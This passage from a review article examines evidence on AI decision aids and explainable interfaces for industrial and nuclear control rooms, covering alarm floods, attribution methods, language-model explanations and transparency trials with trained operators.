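Two of the researchers worked for Hugin Expert, whose software they used to build the influence diagram. That gave them a reason to hope for a better result in the alarm flood, which makes the disappointing result they reported more credible.

### Why the advice may have failed to help

Participants may have been unable to follow the advice in time. During the cooling fault, the learned program's recommended settings oscillated, and Abbas and colleagues say that following them required constant, abrupt changes. The operator had to make these changes by hand while alarms kept arriving, and participants strayed further from the recommended values in the flood. When following the advice becomes impractical, Abbas and colleagues suggest either automating the response completely or leaving it to the operator. A controller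 should make the changes if a setting has to change every few seconds. The suggestion by Abbas and colleagues is close to Bainbridge's objection to having people merely carry out a computer's instructions.

The advice also did not reduce the alarms. Amazu and colleagues report that none of the participants followed the supervisor's instruction to concentrate on the reactor alarm alone during the cooling fault. If people cannot ignore alarms when a supervisor tells them to, on-screen advice is unlikely to work better. Some participants did not notice the advice at first, and others skipped important steps in it.

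Many people in the AI group preferred the ordinary procedures on the same display. Some turned to the AI only when they realised they had no time to work through a full procedure. Others tried to follow both, thought they conflicted, and gave up on the AI. The shorter AI list left out steps from the full procedure, so someone comparing the two in a hurry could easily mistake an omission for a contradiction. This might also explain why the AI group's reaction times to the controller fault varied almost three times as much as the screen group's.

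The flood may not explain the poor result. The cooling fault always came last, when participants were probably tired. It affected a different part of the plant, and nobody could repair it from the control room. The aid was also weaker for this fault, because the researchers found it infeasible to model the whole process and built a smaller model just for this case. A cleaner experiment would present the same fault with few alarms and with many, and vary the order.

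Experienced operators might behave differently from students, but the data don't clearly show how. Overall, participants who knew control rooms better used the AI's suggestions more and found them more helpful. But when Abbas and colleagues looked closely at six people in the AI group, those who knew the industry better tended to prefer the procedures.

### Workload and situation awareness

Mietkiewicz and colleagues conclude that the aid reduced workload, but they have little evidence for this. After each fault, participants rated six aspects of their workload on a standard questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index. The AI group reported less frustration than the screen group (p = 0.02). Neither the other five ratings nor the overall score (p = 0.59) differed significantly.

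The physical measurements are no clearer. Smartwatch data from 31 people showed a slightly lower heart rate in the AI group, with a p-value of 0.05 or 0.09 depending on the test. Skin temperature and the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating, did not differ significantly between the groups. Abbas and colleagues report that average conductance was higher in the AI group, which would normally suggest more stress.

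Eye-tracking glasses showed that the AI group looked mostly at the advice and the controls, and less at the procedures. Their gaze stayed in one place for longer, their eye movements were smaller and slower, and their pupils were narrower. Abbas and colleagues interpret this as more focused work on a task that seemed less demanding, but they also note that a long gaze can be a sign of confusion. The Berlin experiments showed that a long gaze does not prove understanding either.

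The possible loss of situation awareness is more worrying. The two groups' ratings of their own awareness did not differ, but the AI group did clearly worse when the researchers asked three questions during each fault and scored the spoken answers from 1 to 5.

Part of that difference may come from the questions Amazu and colleagues asked, because two of the three were different for each group. People without AI had to say which alarm they should check first, why an alarm had come on and what they intended to do. People with AI had to say what the aid was about, what it had suggested, and whether it was clear what to do and why. Scores on these questions are not really comparable. But both groups were also asked what would now change in the plant and why, and the AI group scored significantly lower on this too. The loss of awareness therefore looks real, although the researchers scored the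 answers themselves and presumably knew which group each person was in.

It would also make sense, because people who work through a full procedure have to check readings and find out what is wrong before they act, while people with a short list of steps can restore the pressure without learning why it fell. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest keeping the aid for times when the operator is too rushed to use the ordinary procedures. This would preserve some practice in diagnosis, but operators would then rely on the aid when they have the least time to check it, and in this experiment the aid did not clearly help under those conditions.

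Abbas and colleagues say in their abstract and conclusion that situation awareness increased with the aid, but their results show that it fell. Within the AI group, awareness scores were higher among people who acknowledged the advice more often. This is weak evidence that following advice improves awareness, because two of the three questions for that group were about the advice.

### Advice that was almost never wrong

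None of the articles describes a planned test with wrong advice. The researchers built the aid for the three faults they then used in the experiment, so it always recognised that something was wrong and soon gave suitable steps. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about automation bias, because operators could not make omission errors when the aid never missed a fault, and they had little opportunity to make commission errors when no wrong diagnosis lasted.

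For one measure, Abbas and colleagues treated the learned program's recommended setting as ideal and recorded any distance from it as human error. That may be reasonable in a simulation where the advice is known to be good. But if the advice were bad, an operator who rejected it would score worse than one who followed it, so the measure can detect under-reliance but not over-reliance.

The measured gains are therefore close to a best case. In the supply fault, the AI group switched to the backup 206 seconds sooner on average. Suppose an aid saved that much time whenever it was right, and that accepting a wrong diagnosis caused an hour's delay. The aid would lose more time than it saved if operators accepted a wrong diagnosis in more than about one case in 18.

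Asking people how much they trust the aid would not show how often they would accept such a diagnosis. One participant in the AI group ignored the AI, relied on the procedures and failed, yet gave the AI a higher trust rating than a participant who had followed it successfully. Abbas and colleagues think this participant believed the advice would have worked, so the rating may have been sensible even though it did not match the participant's behaviour.

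The aid made one brief mistake. In the supply fault, it first named the control valve as the cause, then rechecked ten seconds later and identified the failed nitrogen supply. People in the AI group took about a minute on average to make their first move, so most probably acted after the correction. A proper test would leave the wrong diagnosis on the screen. The aid could name the nitrogen valve as the cause while the flow meter showed a normal flow, once with few alarms and once during an alarm flood. The researchers could then count how many people focused on the valve anyway.

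## How explainable interfaces work and why they are expected to help

If a decision aid attributes a fault to a nitrogen valve while the flow meter reads normal, an operator who knows that the diagnosis depends on the flow can catch the mistake. Explainable interfaces are meant to show operators what a diagnosis depends on. Engineers have designed many of them for industrial plants, using several different techniques, but most of the design studies test the software rather than how operators use it.

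### The argument for explanation

Explainable interfaces are expected to help because operators cannot judge advice that comes without reasons. If the interface also shows the reasons for its advice, operators should be able to compare the advice with what they know and notice errors. Their trust should then depend on how reliable the system is.

Shin, Kang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Concept of understandable diagnostic cause visualization with explainable AI* that operators who receive only a result cannot fully understand the state of the plant, and may lose track of the process or come to distrust the aid. Operators can check unexplained advice by diagnosing the fault themselves and comparing the two answers, but then the aid saves them no work.

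Operators might judge a diagnosis faster if the interface explains the reasons for it. Shin and Lee, in *An Approach to Establishing Operator Trust Through an Explainable Diagnostic Model*, want operators, as the final decision-makers, to have enough information to judge independently even when the model is wrong. Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024), in *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, cite earlier work suggesting that operators naturally test a diagnosis by working out which symptoms the fault should produce and looking for them. An interface can save time by showing those symptoms next to the diagnosis.

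The claim that comparison exposes errors is the weakest of the four. Operators can use a reason to catch a wrong diagnosis only if the reason would have looked different when the diagnosis was right. If a high temperature reading accompanies 90% of overheating faults and 85% of the sensor faults that resemble them, showing the reading barely helps the operator tell the two apart. The reasons for classifying the Tornado as a missile had the same weakness, because they also fitted an aircraft coming in to land.

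Operators can match their trust in a system to its reliability only if they find out afterwards which of its diagnoses were right. They may see enough pump failures to learn how reliably the system diagnoses them, but they will see a fault that occurs once in ten years only about three times in a career.

| Premise | What it requires | Effect of an alarm flood |
|---|---|---|
| Operators cannot judge bare advice | – | More true than usual, because they have no time for their own diagnosis |
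| Reasons let them compare the advice with what they know | Time to read, and knowledge of the plant | Removes most of the reading time |
| The comparison exposes errors | Attention to the readings, and reasons that would differ if the advice were wrong | Draws attention to other alarms |
| Trust follows reliability | Feedback on many earlier diagnoses | Little effect, because the learning has to happen beforehand |

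An operator who gets ten alarms in ten minutes and spends 49 seconds working on each has 11 seconds per alarm left to read an explanation. At a normal reading speed of about 240 words a minute, that is enough for roughly 40 words, with no time left to check them against the plant. Shin and colleagues also warn that an explanation operators don't understand may only confuse them.

### Matching a flood to earlier floods

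Some aids explain a flood by pointing to an earlier one that looked similar and had a known cause. The simplest comparison ignores the order of the alarms and counts how many the two floods share:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the sets of alarms in the two floods. The top of the fraction counts the alarms that occurred in both, and the bottom counts those that occurred in at least one.

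Suppose a boiler has alarms for low feedwater flow, low water level, high temperature and high pressure. An earlier burner fault raised all of these except low feedwater flow, and an earlier pump failure raised all except high pressure. Each earlier flood shares three of the four alarms, so both score 0.75, and the display could accurately present either as a close match.

The order of the alarms might separate the two, but it varies even between floods with the same cause. Manca and Fay (2024), in *Convolutional kernel-based classification of industrial alarm floods*, therefore use the full record of when each alarm was on or off. They tested their method on 310 floods from the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant. Given the whole flood, it identified a median of 100% of floods from known classes, compared with 92% for an older method that compares weighted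 lists of alarms.

However, operators cannot wait for the flood to end. In the first ten minutes, the new method, the weighted lists and two other methods all identified only 63% to 66%, and they took between one and two hours to reach their best results. The weighted lists are therefore about as accurate as the new method when speed matters most, and they are much easier to explain. An operator can compare two lists of alarms, but not the hundreds of numerical features that the new method extracts from them.

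The simulated floods were also mild. The 300 disturbances that caused them each set off about 24 alarms on average, roughly as many as the Milford Haven operators received in one minute.

### Tracing alarms to a cause

An aid can use a model of how faults spread instead of looking for a similar flood. In the boiler example, a stopped pump reduces the feedwater flow, which lowers the water level. With less cold water coming in, the temperature and then the pressure rise. The aid works backwards from the active alarms to find a fault that would produce all of them. The pump failure explains all four alarms, while the burner fault doesn't explain the low flow.

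This lets the operator check the explanation step by step. If the pump is running normally, the first step is wrong and the explanation fails. A list of similar alarm floods doesn't let the operator check the diagnosis in this way.

The quality of the chain depends on the model, which engineers can draw from their knowledge of the plant or software can infer from data. According to Pisiecki and Domański, causal graphs become less effective when measurements are noisy or relationships are nonlinear, and methods that match alarm patterns often fail to find the original disturbance.

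A crude rule sometimes identifies the cause of an alarm storm better than more complex methods. In *Every Alarm Has a Cause*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) simulated alarm storms in telecom networks and tried to identify the device responsible. Picking the device with the earliest critical alarm was right 65% of the time, compared with 62.5% for a language model that could query a map of the network and 57.5% for their own method, which uses the timing of the alarms. On real alarms from a network operator, the crude rule was right 77% of the time.

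The rule can also be explained in one line, which an operator can confirm in the alarm list. But it may work less well in a chemical plant. Manca and Fay point out that arbitrary alarm limits there can prevent the critical alarm from coming first. If the limit for low feedwater flow is too loose, the water-level alarm will sound first and direct attention away from the pump. The rule is also useless if most alarms are critical.

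### Feature attribution, worked by hand

A popular method of feature attribution, called SHAP, divides the credit for a diagnosis among the readings by using Shapley values, which come from game theory. Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes*, give a version of the formula, which in slightly different notation is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

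Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ sensors, and $S$ is any group of them that leaves out sensor $i$. The value $v(S)$ is the model's output when the sensors in $S$ have their actual readings and the others have typical ones. The term in square brackets is the change in output when sensor $i$ switches to its actual reading. The fraction in front gives equal weight to every order in which the sensors could switch.

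Suppose an aid diagnoses overheating from a boiler's temperature, steam pressure and water level. With typical values for all three, it estimates a 5% probability of overheating. Replacing just one typical value with the actual reading raises the probability to 35% for temperature, 15% for pressure or 10% for water level. Replacing two raises it to 80% for temperature and pressure, 45% for temperature and water level, or 25% for pressure and water level. With all three actual readings, the probability is 95%.

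Three sensors can switch in six orders. The table shows how many percentage points each sensor adds when its turn comes.

| Order | Temperature | Pressure | Water level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, pressure, level | 30 | 45 | 15 |
| Temperature, level, pressure | 30 | 50 | 10 |
| Pressure, temperature, level | 65 | 10 | 15 |
| Pressure, level, temperature | 70 | 10 | 10 |
| Level, temperature, pressure | 35 | 50 | 5 |
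| Level, pressure, temperature | 70 | 15 | 5 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **50** | **30** | **10** |

The averages add up to 90 points, the full rise from 5% to 95%, but they don't show how much each sensor's effect depends on the other readings. Temperature adds 30 points on its own but 70 when the other two readings already suggest overheating.

If each of three sensors can be set to either its typical or its actual reading, there are eight combinations. Shin and colleagues' nuclear model uses 391 readings, which have more than $10^{117}$ combinations. That is too many to evaluate, so software can only estimate Shapley values for a model of that size.

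An attribution can sometimes expose a bad sensor. Suppose the temperature sensor fails and reads high while the pressure and water level are normal. The aid raises the probability of overheating from its starting value of 5% to 35%, and the entire increase comes from temperature. An operator who knows that real overheating also raises the pressure has a good reason to suspect the sensor. But the operator has to notice that pressure is missing from the list of contributing factors, which is easy to overlook in a hurry.

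Some displays deliberately remove even clearer clues. Unusually low pressure, for example, would count against overheating and get a negative value. Shin and colleagues leave out negative values so that operators can focus on likely causes without being confused by conflicting information. They also use a model of how mass and energy flow through the plant to remove reasons that make no physical sense. Both steps make the explanation easier to understand. But the diagnostic model still used the evidence that the display removes, and a physically absurd reason may be the best sign that the diagnosis is wrong.

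Attribution methods can also disagree. Gravanis and colleagues compared SHAP with integrated gradients on a classifier for faults in the Tennessee Eastman process. Integrated gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each reading as that reading moves from a reference value to its actual one. When the reactor's cooling-water temperature varied, both methods picked out the reactor temperature, the cooling-water temperature and the cooling-water valve. When the composition of a feed varied, SHAP picked out the compressor's work and the separator's cooling-water temperature, while integrated gradients picked out the reactor's cooling-water temperature and valve.

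The classifier was 99% accurate on both faults, so its accuracy did not reveal the disagreement. None of the four variables measures the composition of the feed, where the second fault lay. An operator who used either attribution to find the cause would have looked in the wrong part of the plant.

Gravanis and colleagues thought SHAP might be the more informative method here because the variables it picked had deviated further from normal. The size of the deviation is a doubtful test of this. *Knowledge-Graph-Guided Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Explainable Root Cause Analysis in Automotive HiL Validation* (2026) cites research on the same simulated plant in which the variables that deviated most were often symptoms rather than causes.

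Attributions may be more useful to engineers improving a model than to operators. In *Explainable AI Models for Enhancing Operator Reliability During Reactor Design-Based Accidents*, Najar and Wang (2026) used them to find out why a model had misclassified some simulated or recorded accident data, and checked the explanations against engineering principles. Unlike an operator, they already knew which classifications were wrong.

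### Counterfactuals and confidence

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to be different for the aid to reach another conclusion. For example, it might show that the boiler would look normal if its temperature were 20 degrees lower. *Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations* (2025) uses a method of this kind. A neural network first learns to reproduce normal sets of readings, so that it reproduces abnormal ones badly. The software then looks for a small correction to the abnormal readings $x$ by minimising

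$$(1-\alpha)\,\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert x_{\text{corr}} - AE(x_{\text{corr}})\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\lVert x_{\text{corr}} - x\rVert_1$$

Here $x_{\text{corr}}$ is the corrected set of readings and $AE(x_{\text{corr}})$ is the network's reproduction of it. The first term is small when the corrected readings look normal. The second penalises large corrections and favours changing only a few readings. The weight $\alpha$, set at 0.8, balances the two. The operator sees graphs of the three readings that needed the most correction, alongside the network's estimates of their normal values.

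This method assumes that a fault disturbs only a few readings. That may be true early on, but it is less likely once the fault has spread through the plant and caused an alarm flood. The correction also applies only to the readings and does not tell the operator what to do. For example, replacing a high temperature reading with a normal one makes the data look healthy but does not cool the boiler.

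A stated confidence level is the quickest explanation to read. If it is accurate, it also shows which diagnoses are worth checking. In the earlier example of a 20-second check, checking was worthwhile whenever the aid was less than about 97.9% likely to be right, so an operator could check a diagnosis with 80% confidence and accept one with 99%.

But many models produce percentages that do not mean this. A classifier commonly calculates a raw score $z_i$ for each fault it knows and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

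$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Scores of 6, 3 and 3 for three faults give the first fault a probability of 91%. Scores of 1, −2 and −2 give it the same probability, because only the differences between the scores matter. A fault unlike anything in the training data can therefore get the same confidence as a perfect match if it is slightly closer to one known fault than to the others.

*A Trustworthy Industrial Fault Diagnosis Architecture* (2025) asks a language model the same question several times and uses the share of matching answers as the confidence score. The paper describes this as more reliable than asking the model how sure it is. The score measures consistency rather than accuracy, so a model that makes the same mistake every time will have 100% confidence.

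### A nuclear diagnosis display

A control-room display has to combine several such techniques in limited screen space. In *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, Cho and Lee (2026) decided what to include by listing the mistakes operators might make: missing an alarm in an overload, believing a faulty sensor, confusing two causes or misjudging the time available. They then arranged the information in the order operators would need it.

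The example in Cho and Lee's slides is a rising water level in the hotwell, the part of a condenser where condensed steam collects. An indicator starts blinking when the software detects an abnormal state, which can happen before any alarm. The operator then opens a single screen with the following information.

| Information | Visible at once | After a click |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Most likely state and the number of its procedure | Other candidates, with a confidence level for each |
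| Time left | Colour-coded time until a reactor trip, an automatic shutdown | The variables that could cause the trip and their margins |
| Reasons | Plant diagram with systems coloured red, orange or yellow by their contribution | Key variables, current values and graphs |
| Procedure entry conditions | Whether each condition is true or false | Values, setpoints and graphs |
| Sensor checks | Suspect signals, if the software has found any | Details of those signals |

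The time until a trip helps the operator decide how much of the rest to read. In the simplest case, it is the distance to the limit divided by the rate of change. If a level is 15 percentage points below its trip limit and rising by 1.5 points a minute, the operator has ten minutes. Cho and Lee use a predictive model instead, because plant variables rarely change at a constant rate.

The entry conditions are probably the most useful check on the diagnosis. A nuclear operator responds to an abnormal event by choosing a written procedure, and each procedure lists the conditions for starting it. These conditions can be checked against the readings without relying on the diagnostic model, so a row of "false" entries can contradict a confident diagnosis, whereas an attribution can only describe how the model reached that diagnosis.

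Hiding the confidence levels is harder to justify. Cho and Lee want operators to compare several candidate diagnoses instead of receiving a single confirmed one, but the opening screen shows only one, without its confidence level. An operator in a hurry would see the same name in the same yellow panel whether the confidence was 95% or 40%. The number would take up little space, and the other candidates could stay hidden until the operator clicks to see them when the first has a much higher confidence level.

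When the operator selects another candidate diagnosis, the rest of the display updates to match. This makes it easy to explore each possibility, but the operator sees reasons for whichever diagnosis is selected. Someone who already suspects a fault could select it and take the coloured diagram as confirmation. Showing two candidates side by side, with the readings that distinguish them, would test that suspicion better.

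### A language model on top of a diagnostic engine

Operators may still have questions that a fixed display does not answer. Argonne National Laboratory in the United States therefore added a language model to PRO-AID, its diagnostic software for nuclear plants. PRO-AID compares the plant's readings with equations for how healthy equipment behaves. Each equation has a residual, the difference between its two sides, which should be close to zero.

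Dave and colleagues tested the combination on a facility that circulates liquid sodium. In one of its heat exchangers, hot sodium gives up heat to cold sodium. If both sides have the same flow and no heat escapes, a simplified residual is

$$r = (T_{\text{hot,in}} - T_{\text{hot,out}}) - (T_{\text{cold,out}} - T_{\text{cold,in}})$$

Suppose the hot side cools from 300 to 200 °C while the cold side warms from 150 to 250 °C. Both change by 100 degrees, so the residual is zero. If the thermometer at the hot outlet reads 10 degrees too high, the residual becomes −10.

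It takes several residuals to identify which thermometer is wrong. The facility's staff added a 10-degree error to the hot-outlet reading, and about a minute later five residuals differed from zero by more than measurement noise would explain. Three of them came from equations that used a calculated temperature in place of a reading from one of the other thermometers. These equations still failed to balance without those readings, so those thermometers were probably sound. PRO-AID correctly identified the hot-outlet sensor as the faulty one.

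GPT-4 then explained the diagnosis. It could process only about 12 pages of text at a time, so a program called the symbolic engine selected the relevant facts about sensors, residuals and possible faults. GPT-4's explanation named the right sensor and listed the residuals and the readings behind them, but it contained about 100 words and codes, more than twice what an operator could read in the 11 spare seconds.

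GPT-4's other answers show how an explanation can be correct but of little use. When asked why PRO-AID had ruled out the other faults, GPT-4 correctly replied that they would have triggered a different set of residuals. But it did not say which residuals each fault would have triggered, so an operator could not check the explanation.

When GPT-4 was asked about a healthy thermometer, it wrote that the sensor's average was rising and its readings were "becoming less consistent", but concluded that the sensor was operating normally. It had called a sudden rise in the faulty sensor's average and variability a possible fault. The conclusions may have differed because the faulty sensor's changes were more sudden, but GPT-4 did not give that reason. Dave and colleagues counted the answer as correct because its conclusion was correct. The argument for explanation depends on operators comparing the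 reasons with the conclusion, and an operator who did so here might have rejected a correct answer.

According to a press release quoted in Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*, the symbolic engine constrains the language model's output, "which acts to eliminate hallucinations". Supplying accurate facts should reduce hallucinations, but one demonstration with one faulty sensor cannot show that it eliminates them. *PS-HalluBench* (2026), a test of language models on power-system problems, distinguishes claims that contradict the facts from claims that contradict the information supplied to the model. In a control room, the second kind of error would give the operator a false explanation of a correct diagnosis.

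Such errors can follow a dangerous pattern, in which the text presents evidence against a conclusion as support for it. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), language models turned feature attributions for credit decisions into prose. Every model stated at least 90% of the input values correctly, but the models sometimes reversed the direction of an input's effect. In 86% of these reversals, the text presented a factor in the applicant's favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision. The equivalent in a plant would be to list low steam pressure as a reason for diagnosing overheating, when it is evidence against that diagnosis.

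Software can catch some of these mistakes. The system in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) extracts the importance, direction and value of each input from the finished text, compares them with the original Shapley table and sends any mismatches back for correction. In *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026), a separate engine makes every diagnostic decision and the language model only puts it into words, so each claim should correspond to specific evidence. If the evidence is already in a table, though, a fixed sentence with the numbers filled in would be less risky than free text. It would also be less impressive, which may be an advantage if *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) is right that explanations written by language models work more as cues to trust than as decision aids.

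The risk increases if the language model can overrule the engine. In *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, Kim (2026) gave seven language models data from 150 runs of the Tennessee Eastman process, first without and then with a diagnosis from a conventional statistical tool. The language models were right 64.7% of the time without the tool's diagnosis and 77.4% with it. The tool alone was right 83.3% of the time, so adding a language model made the final diagnosis less accurate.

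The language models lost more correct answers by ignoring the tool's good advice than by following its bad advice. In 295 cases the tool was right and the language model's first answer was wrong, and in 140 of these the final answer was still wrong. In the 99 cases where only the language model was right at first, it gave up its correct answer 15 times. The models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never accepted a correction from the tool, while Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 97% of the tool's corrections but kept only a quarter of its own correct answers when the tool was wrong.

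Telling the models to weigh both sources did not help. Accuracy was 76.1% with that instruction, and fell to 72.2% when the prompt also included the model's own earlier diagnosis. Kim chose a tool that made enough mistakes for its diagnoses to differ from those of the language models, so the loss in accuracy might be different with another tool. Even so, a plant that adds a language model to a tested diagnostic engine should compare the combination with the engine alone.

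*Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework* (2025) describes a system for a nuclear application that sends some questions to diagnostic tools and answers others by adding knowledge about the plant to the language model's prompt. Operators would need to know which method produced an answer, because only answers from the diagnostic tools are backed by a separate calculation.

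### Unfamiliar faults and failed sensors

The design studies show that software can diagnose many simulated faults and present its reasons on a screen. Much of the evidence on accuracy comes from a single simulated plant, the Tennessee Eastman process. Manca and Fay explain that this is because companies are reluctant to share their data and because causing faults in a real plant could injure people or damage equipment. Cho and Lee warn that models trained on simulator data can perform worse on data from an actual plant.

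These studies do not show that explanations help operators. Cho and Lee expect their display to reduce mental effort and improve situation awareness, but they leave a trial with operators to future work. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) makes a similar claim for a GPT-4o assistant that correctly attributed a lack of power to fully inserted control rods. This result shows that the assistant can interpret readings, but not that it makes an operator's work easier. Argonne has used PRO-AID in simulator studies with nuclear operators, but the sodium demonstration did not measure how the explanations affected anyone.

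Faults outside the training data are a problem for the explanation as well as the diagnosis. A classifier limited to a fixed list of faults will choose the most similar one, and an attribution will then explain that choice. Manca and Fay add a test for floods that match no known class, but someone has to set its threshold. The aid will reject floods it could have identified if the threshold is too strict, and assign new faults to known classes if it is too lenient.

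Causal models can make less harmful errors. *MATERO-RCA* (2026) analysed nine errors by a method that searches for the variables where a fault began. Seven involved faults that spread in ways almost absent from the training data. In all seven, the method found the true starting points but added one variable that was only a consequence of the fault. An operator would waste some time checking the extra variable but would still have the true starting points on the list.

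PRO-AID should handle unfamiliar faults better because its equations describe healthy equipment, and Argonne says users need not supply a list of possible faults. It also removes a failed sensor automatically and recalculates the values that depended on it. But each removal leaves fewer readings for checking the other sensors. One bad thermometer is easy to identify among many good ones, but with instruments in as poor a state as Milford Haven's, too few sound readings might remain to identify the bad ones.

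If the software does not detect a failed sensor, the explanation will present the false reading as correct. Cho and Lee's display lists sensor problems only when the software has detected them, so when the space is empty, an operator cannot tell from the screen whether the sensors are working or the software has missed a failure.

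## Trials of transparent automation with trained operators

Licensed nuclear operators, ship's navigators and air traffic controllers have tried displays that show what automation is doing and why. Nuclear crews did better when the displays covered simple automatic devices, but not when they covered a program working through a procedure. Navigators understood an automatic ship better when they saw the reasons for its actions, though it took them longer. None of the trials reported including an alarm flood, and outside the nuclear simulator they mostly measured understanding, effort or opinion. The trials therefore provide little evidence on whether trained operators would notice the automation's mistakes.

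### Three experiments with nuclear crews

Operators can't see much of a nuclear plant's automation at work. For example, an interlock may stop a pump from starting because a valve is shut, but an operator who presses "start" sees only that nothing happens. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested whether making such automation visible helps. They ran three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator at the Halden laboratory in Norway.

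The first two experiments covered automation of single components, such as interlocks, controllers, automatic protections and programs that run local equipment. In the pump example, a transparent display would show that an interlock was active and which valve had triggered it. Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that such displays appear to improve human performance.

In the third experiment, the automation carried out the steps of a procedure while the crew followed its work on dedicated displays. The benefit did not recur, so Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution about applying the principle to agents, meaning software that pursues a task through a series of its own actions.

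The displays may have overloaded the crews. In their 2020 report, Skraaning and colleagues cite the 2019 article for a 2009 experiment at Halden in which transparency could overload operators and distract them from their core tasks. This was presumably the third experiment, since the other two went well. They also expect that displaying everything the automation does would almost certainly give operators too much information.

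The location of the information may also matter. A note about an interlock can appear beside the pump symbol, where the operator is already looking. With a dedicated display, the crew has to look away from the plant to see what the automation is doing, then back to check whether it is working.

Another possible reason is that licensed operators already know the procedures. If a screen shows that the automation has reached step 14, they can probably guess why, and they have nothing to do except keep watching. To supervise it properly, they would have to work out whether step 14 suits the current state of the plant, which may take as much thought as carrying out the step themselves. The state of an interlock is harder to guess, and operators who see it know immediately to open the valve.

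These explanations are inferences, and they lead to different designs. If the information overloaded the crews, designers should show less of it. If it was in the wrong place, they should move it onto the plant diagrams. If the crews already knew it, designers could leave it out. The experiments cannot separate these explanations because the third experiment changed both the type of automation and the type of display. There may also have been a benefit too small to detect.

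A decision aid that diagnoses faults resembles both kinds of automation. Like an interlock, it acts on grounds that the operator cannot see, so displaying them should give the operator new information. But as with the procedure program, the operator has to judge a whole line of reasoning and cannot do so by checking a single valve. The Halden results do not show which resemblance matters more.

Some automation may need no display. Skraaning and colleagues give the example of electronic stability control, which silently corrects skids in cars and saves thousands of lives a year. Reading about it during a skid would not help the driver. The same approach failed in the 737 MAX, where designers hid a function that depended on one unreliable sensor reading.

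For AI that is too complex to understand fully, Skraaning and colleagues suggest a "translucent box", which would give operators a simplified rationale that lets them justify the automation's decisions and build trust in them. This aim is risky for a decision aid, because a convincing justification for a wrong diagnosis would also build trust. Skraaning and colleagues also note that trust has many sources unrelated to how much information people receive.

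### What the agent is doing, why, and what it expects

Designers of a transparent agent have to choose what it should show. The best-known guide is the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues developed for people working with computer agents in military command and control. It has three levels, one for each part of situation awareness. The table applies them to an imaginary agent that controls a boiler's feedwater.

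| Level | What the display shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the agent is doing or trying to do | Starting standby pump B |
| 2 | Why | Pump A is running, but its flow has dropped by half |
| 3 | What the agent expects | Water level back to normal in four minutes |

The third level may be the most useful for catching a mistake, because it gives the operator a prediction to check. If the water level is still falling after four minutes, something is wrong with the agent's diagnosis or with pump B. But the operator has to wait four minutes to find out.

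The levels are usually cumulative, so a level 3 display contains all three lines. Adding a level does not always improve the display. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) based its explanations on the same three parts of situation awareness. In one scenario, the first level announced a running pedestrian, the second added that the pedestrian intended to cross, and the third added a 90% risk of hitting them. People trusted the car significantly more at the second level than at the first or third. They could probably work out the collision risk themselves once they knew that the pedestrian was about to cross.

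The same study found a higher mental workload at the second level than at the first or with no explanation, especially when the explanation was only visual. At the third level, workload was about the same as with no explanation. If reading the extra information had raised workload, the third level should have been at least as demanding as the second, because it included the same information and more. The study suggests that its design may be responsible. The participants were people in automated cars rather than trained operators, and their trust does not show how well they would have taken over.

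Skraaning and colleagues report that tests of the SAT model itself have given mixed results. Task performance sometimes improved with each level, as predicted, and sometimes did not, even in experiments by the same researchers. Effects on workload were mostly weak and not statistically significant, but a 2020 experiment by Guznov and colleagues, in which people supervised a robot following a path, found large effects on some aspects of workload. Effects on trust were convincing in one study but appeared only in particular blocks of data in another.

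There was surprisingly little evidence about situation awareness, even though the model is named after it. Three of the publications reported no observations of it, and Guznov and colleagues found no effect. Only a 2016 study by Selkowitz and colleagues found several of the predicted improvements. Skraaning and colleagues call these effects small but give their size as an η² of 0.6 to 0.7, which would mean they accounted for 60% to 70% of the variation in scores. The figure is probably a misprint for 0.06 to 0.07.

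Designers interpret the levels differently, which is part of the problem. Skraaning and colleagues found the same kind of information at different levels in different interfaces, and sometimes at more than one level in the same interface. This makes it hard to know whether the model or the interface caused the failure when a prediction is wrong. The researchers also wanted more comparisons with a display without transparency.

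With cumulative levels, researchers also can't tell whether a later line would help without the earlier ones. If operators did better with all three lines about the feedwater pump than with the first two, the forecast might have helped only in combination with the reason, or it might have been enough without it. To find out, an experiment would have to show the forecast without the reason. This matters in an alarm flood, when operators may have time to read only one line.

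Van de Merwe (2023), who studies the supervision of autonomous ships, is less sceptical and quotes a systematic review by the same research group that found transparency had a "promising effect" on performance without adding mental workload. The review covered 17 articles and limited this conclusion to people who respond to an agent's proposals or supervise its work. This finding is compatible with the criticism of SAT, because transparent displays may often help even if the model does not reliably predict which information will help, or how much.

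The benefit may also depend on what else the automation provides. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), additional information improved performance only when the automation also recommended a decision, perhaps because people mainly use the information to judge a recommendation. This result is harder to reconcile with the first two Halden experiments, in which the automation controlled components and the displays showed its activity. Perhaps information about a hidden interlock helps because it changes what the operator can do, whereas extra data about a decision helps only when there is a recommendation to judge.

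### Navigators and an automatic ship

At sea, automation has to follow collision regulations that the human supervisor knows well, so a navigator who sees an autonomous ship turn to starboard can ask whether the regulations call for that turn. But the supervisor may be ashore and may have had no part in the decision.

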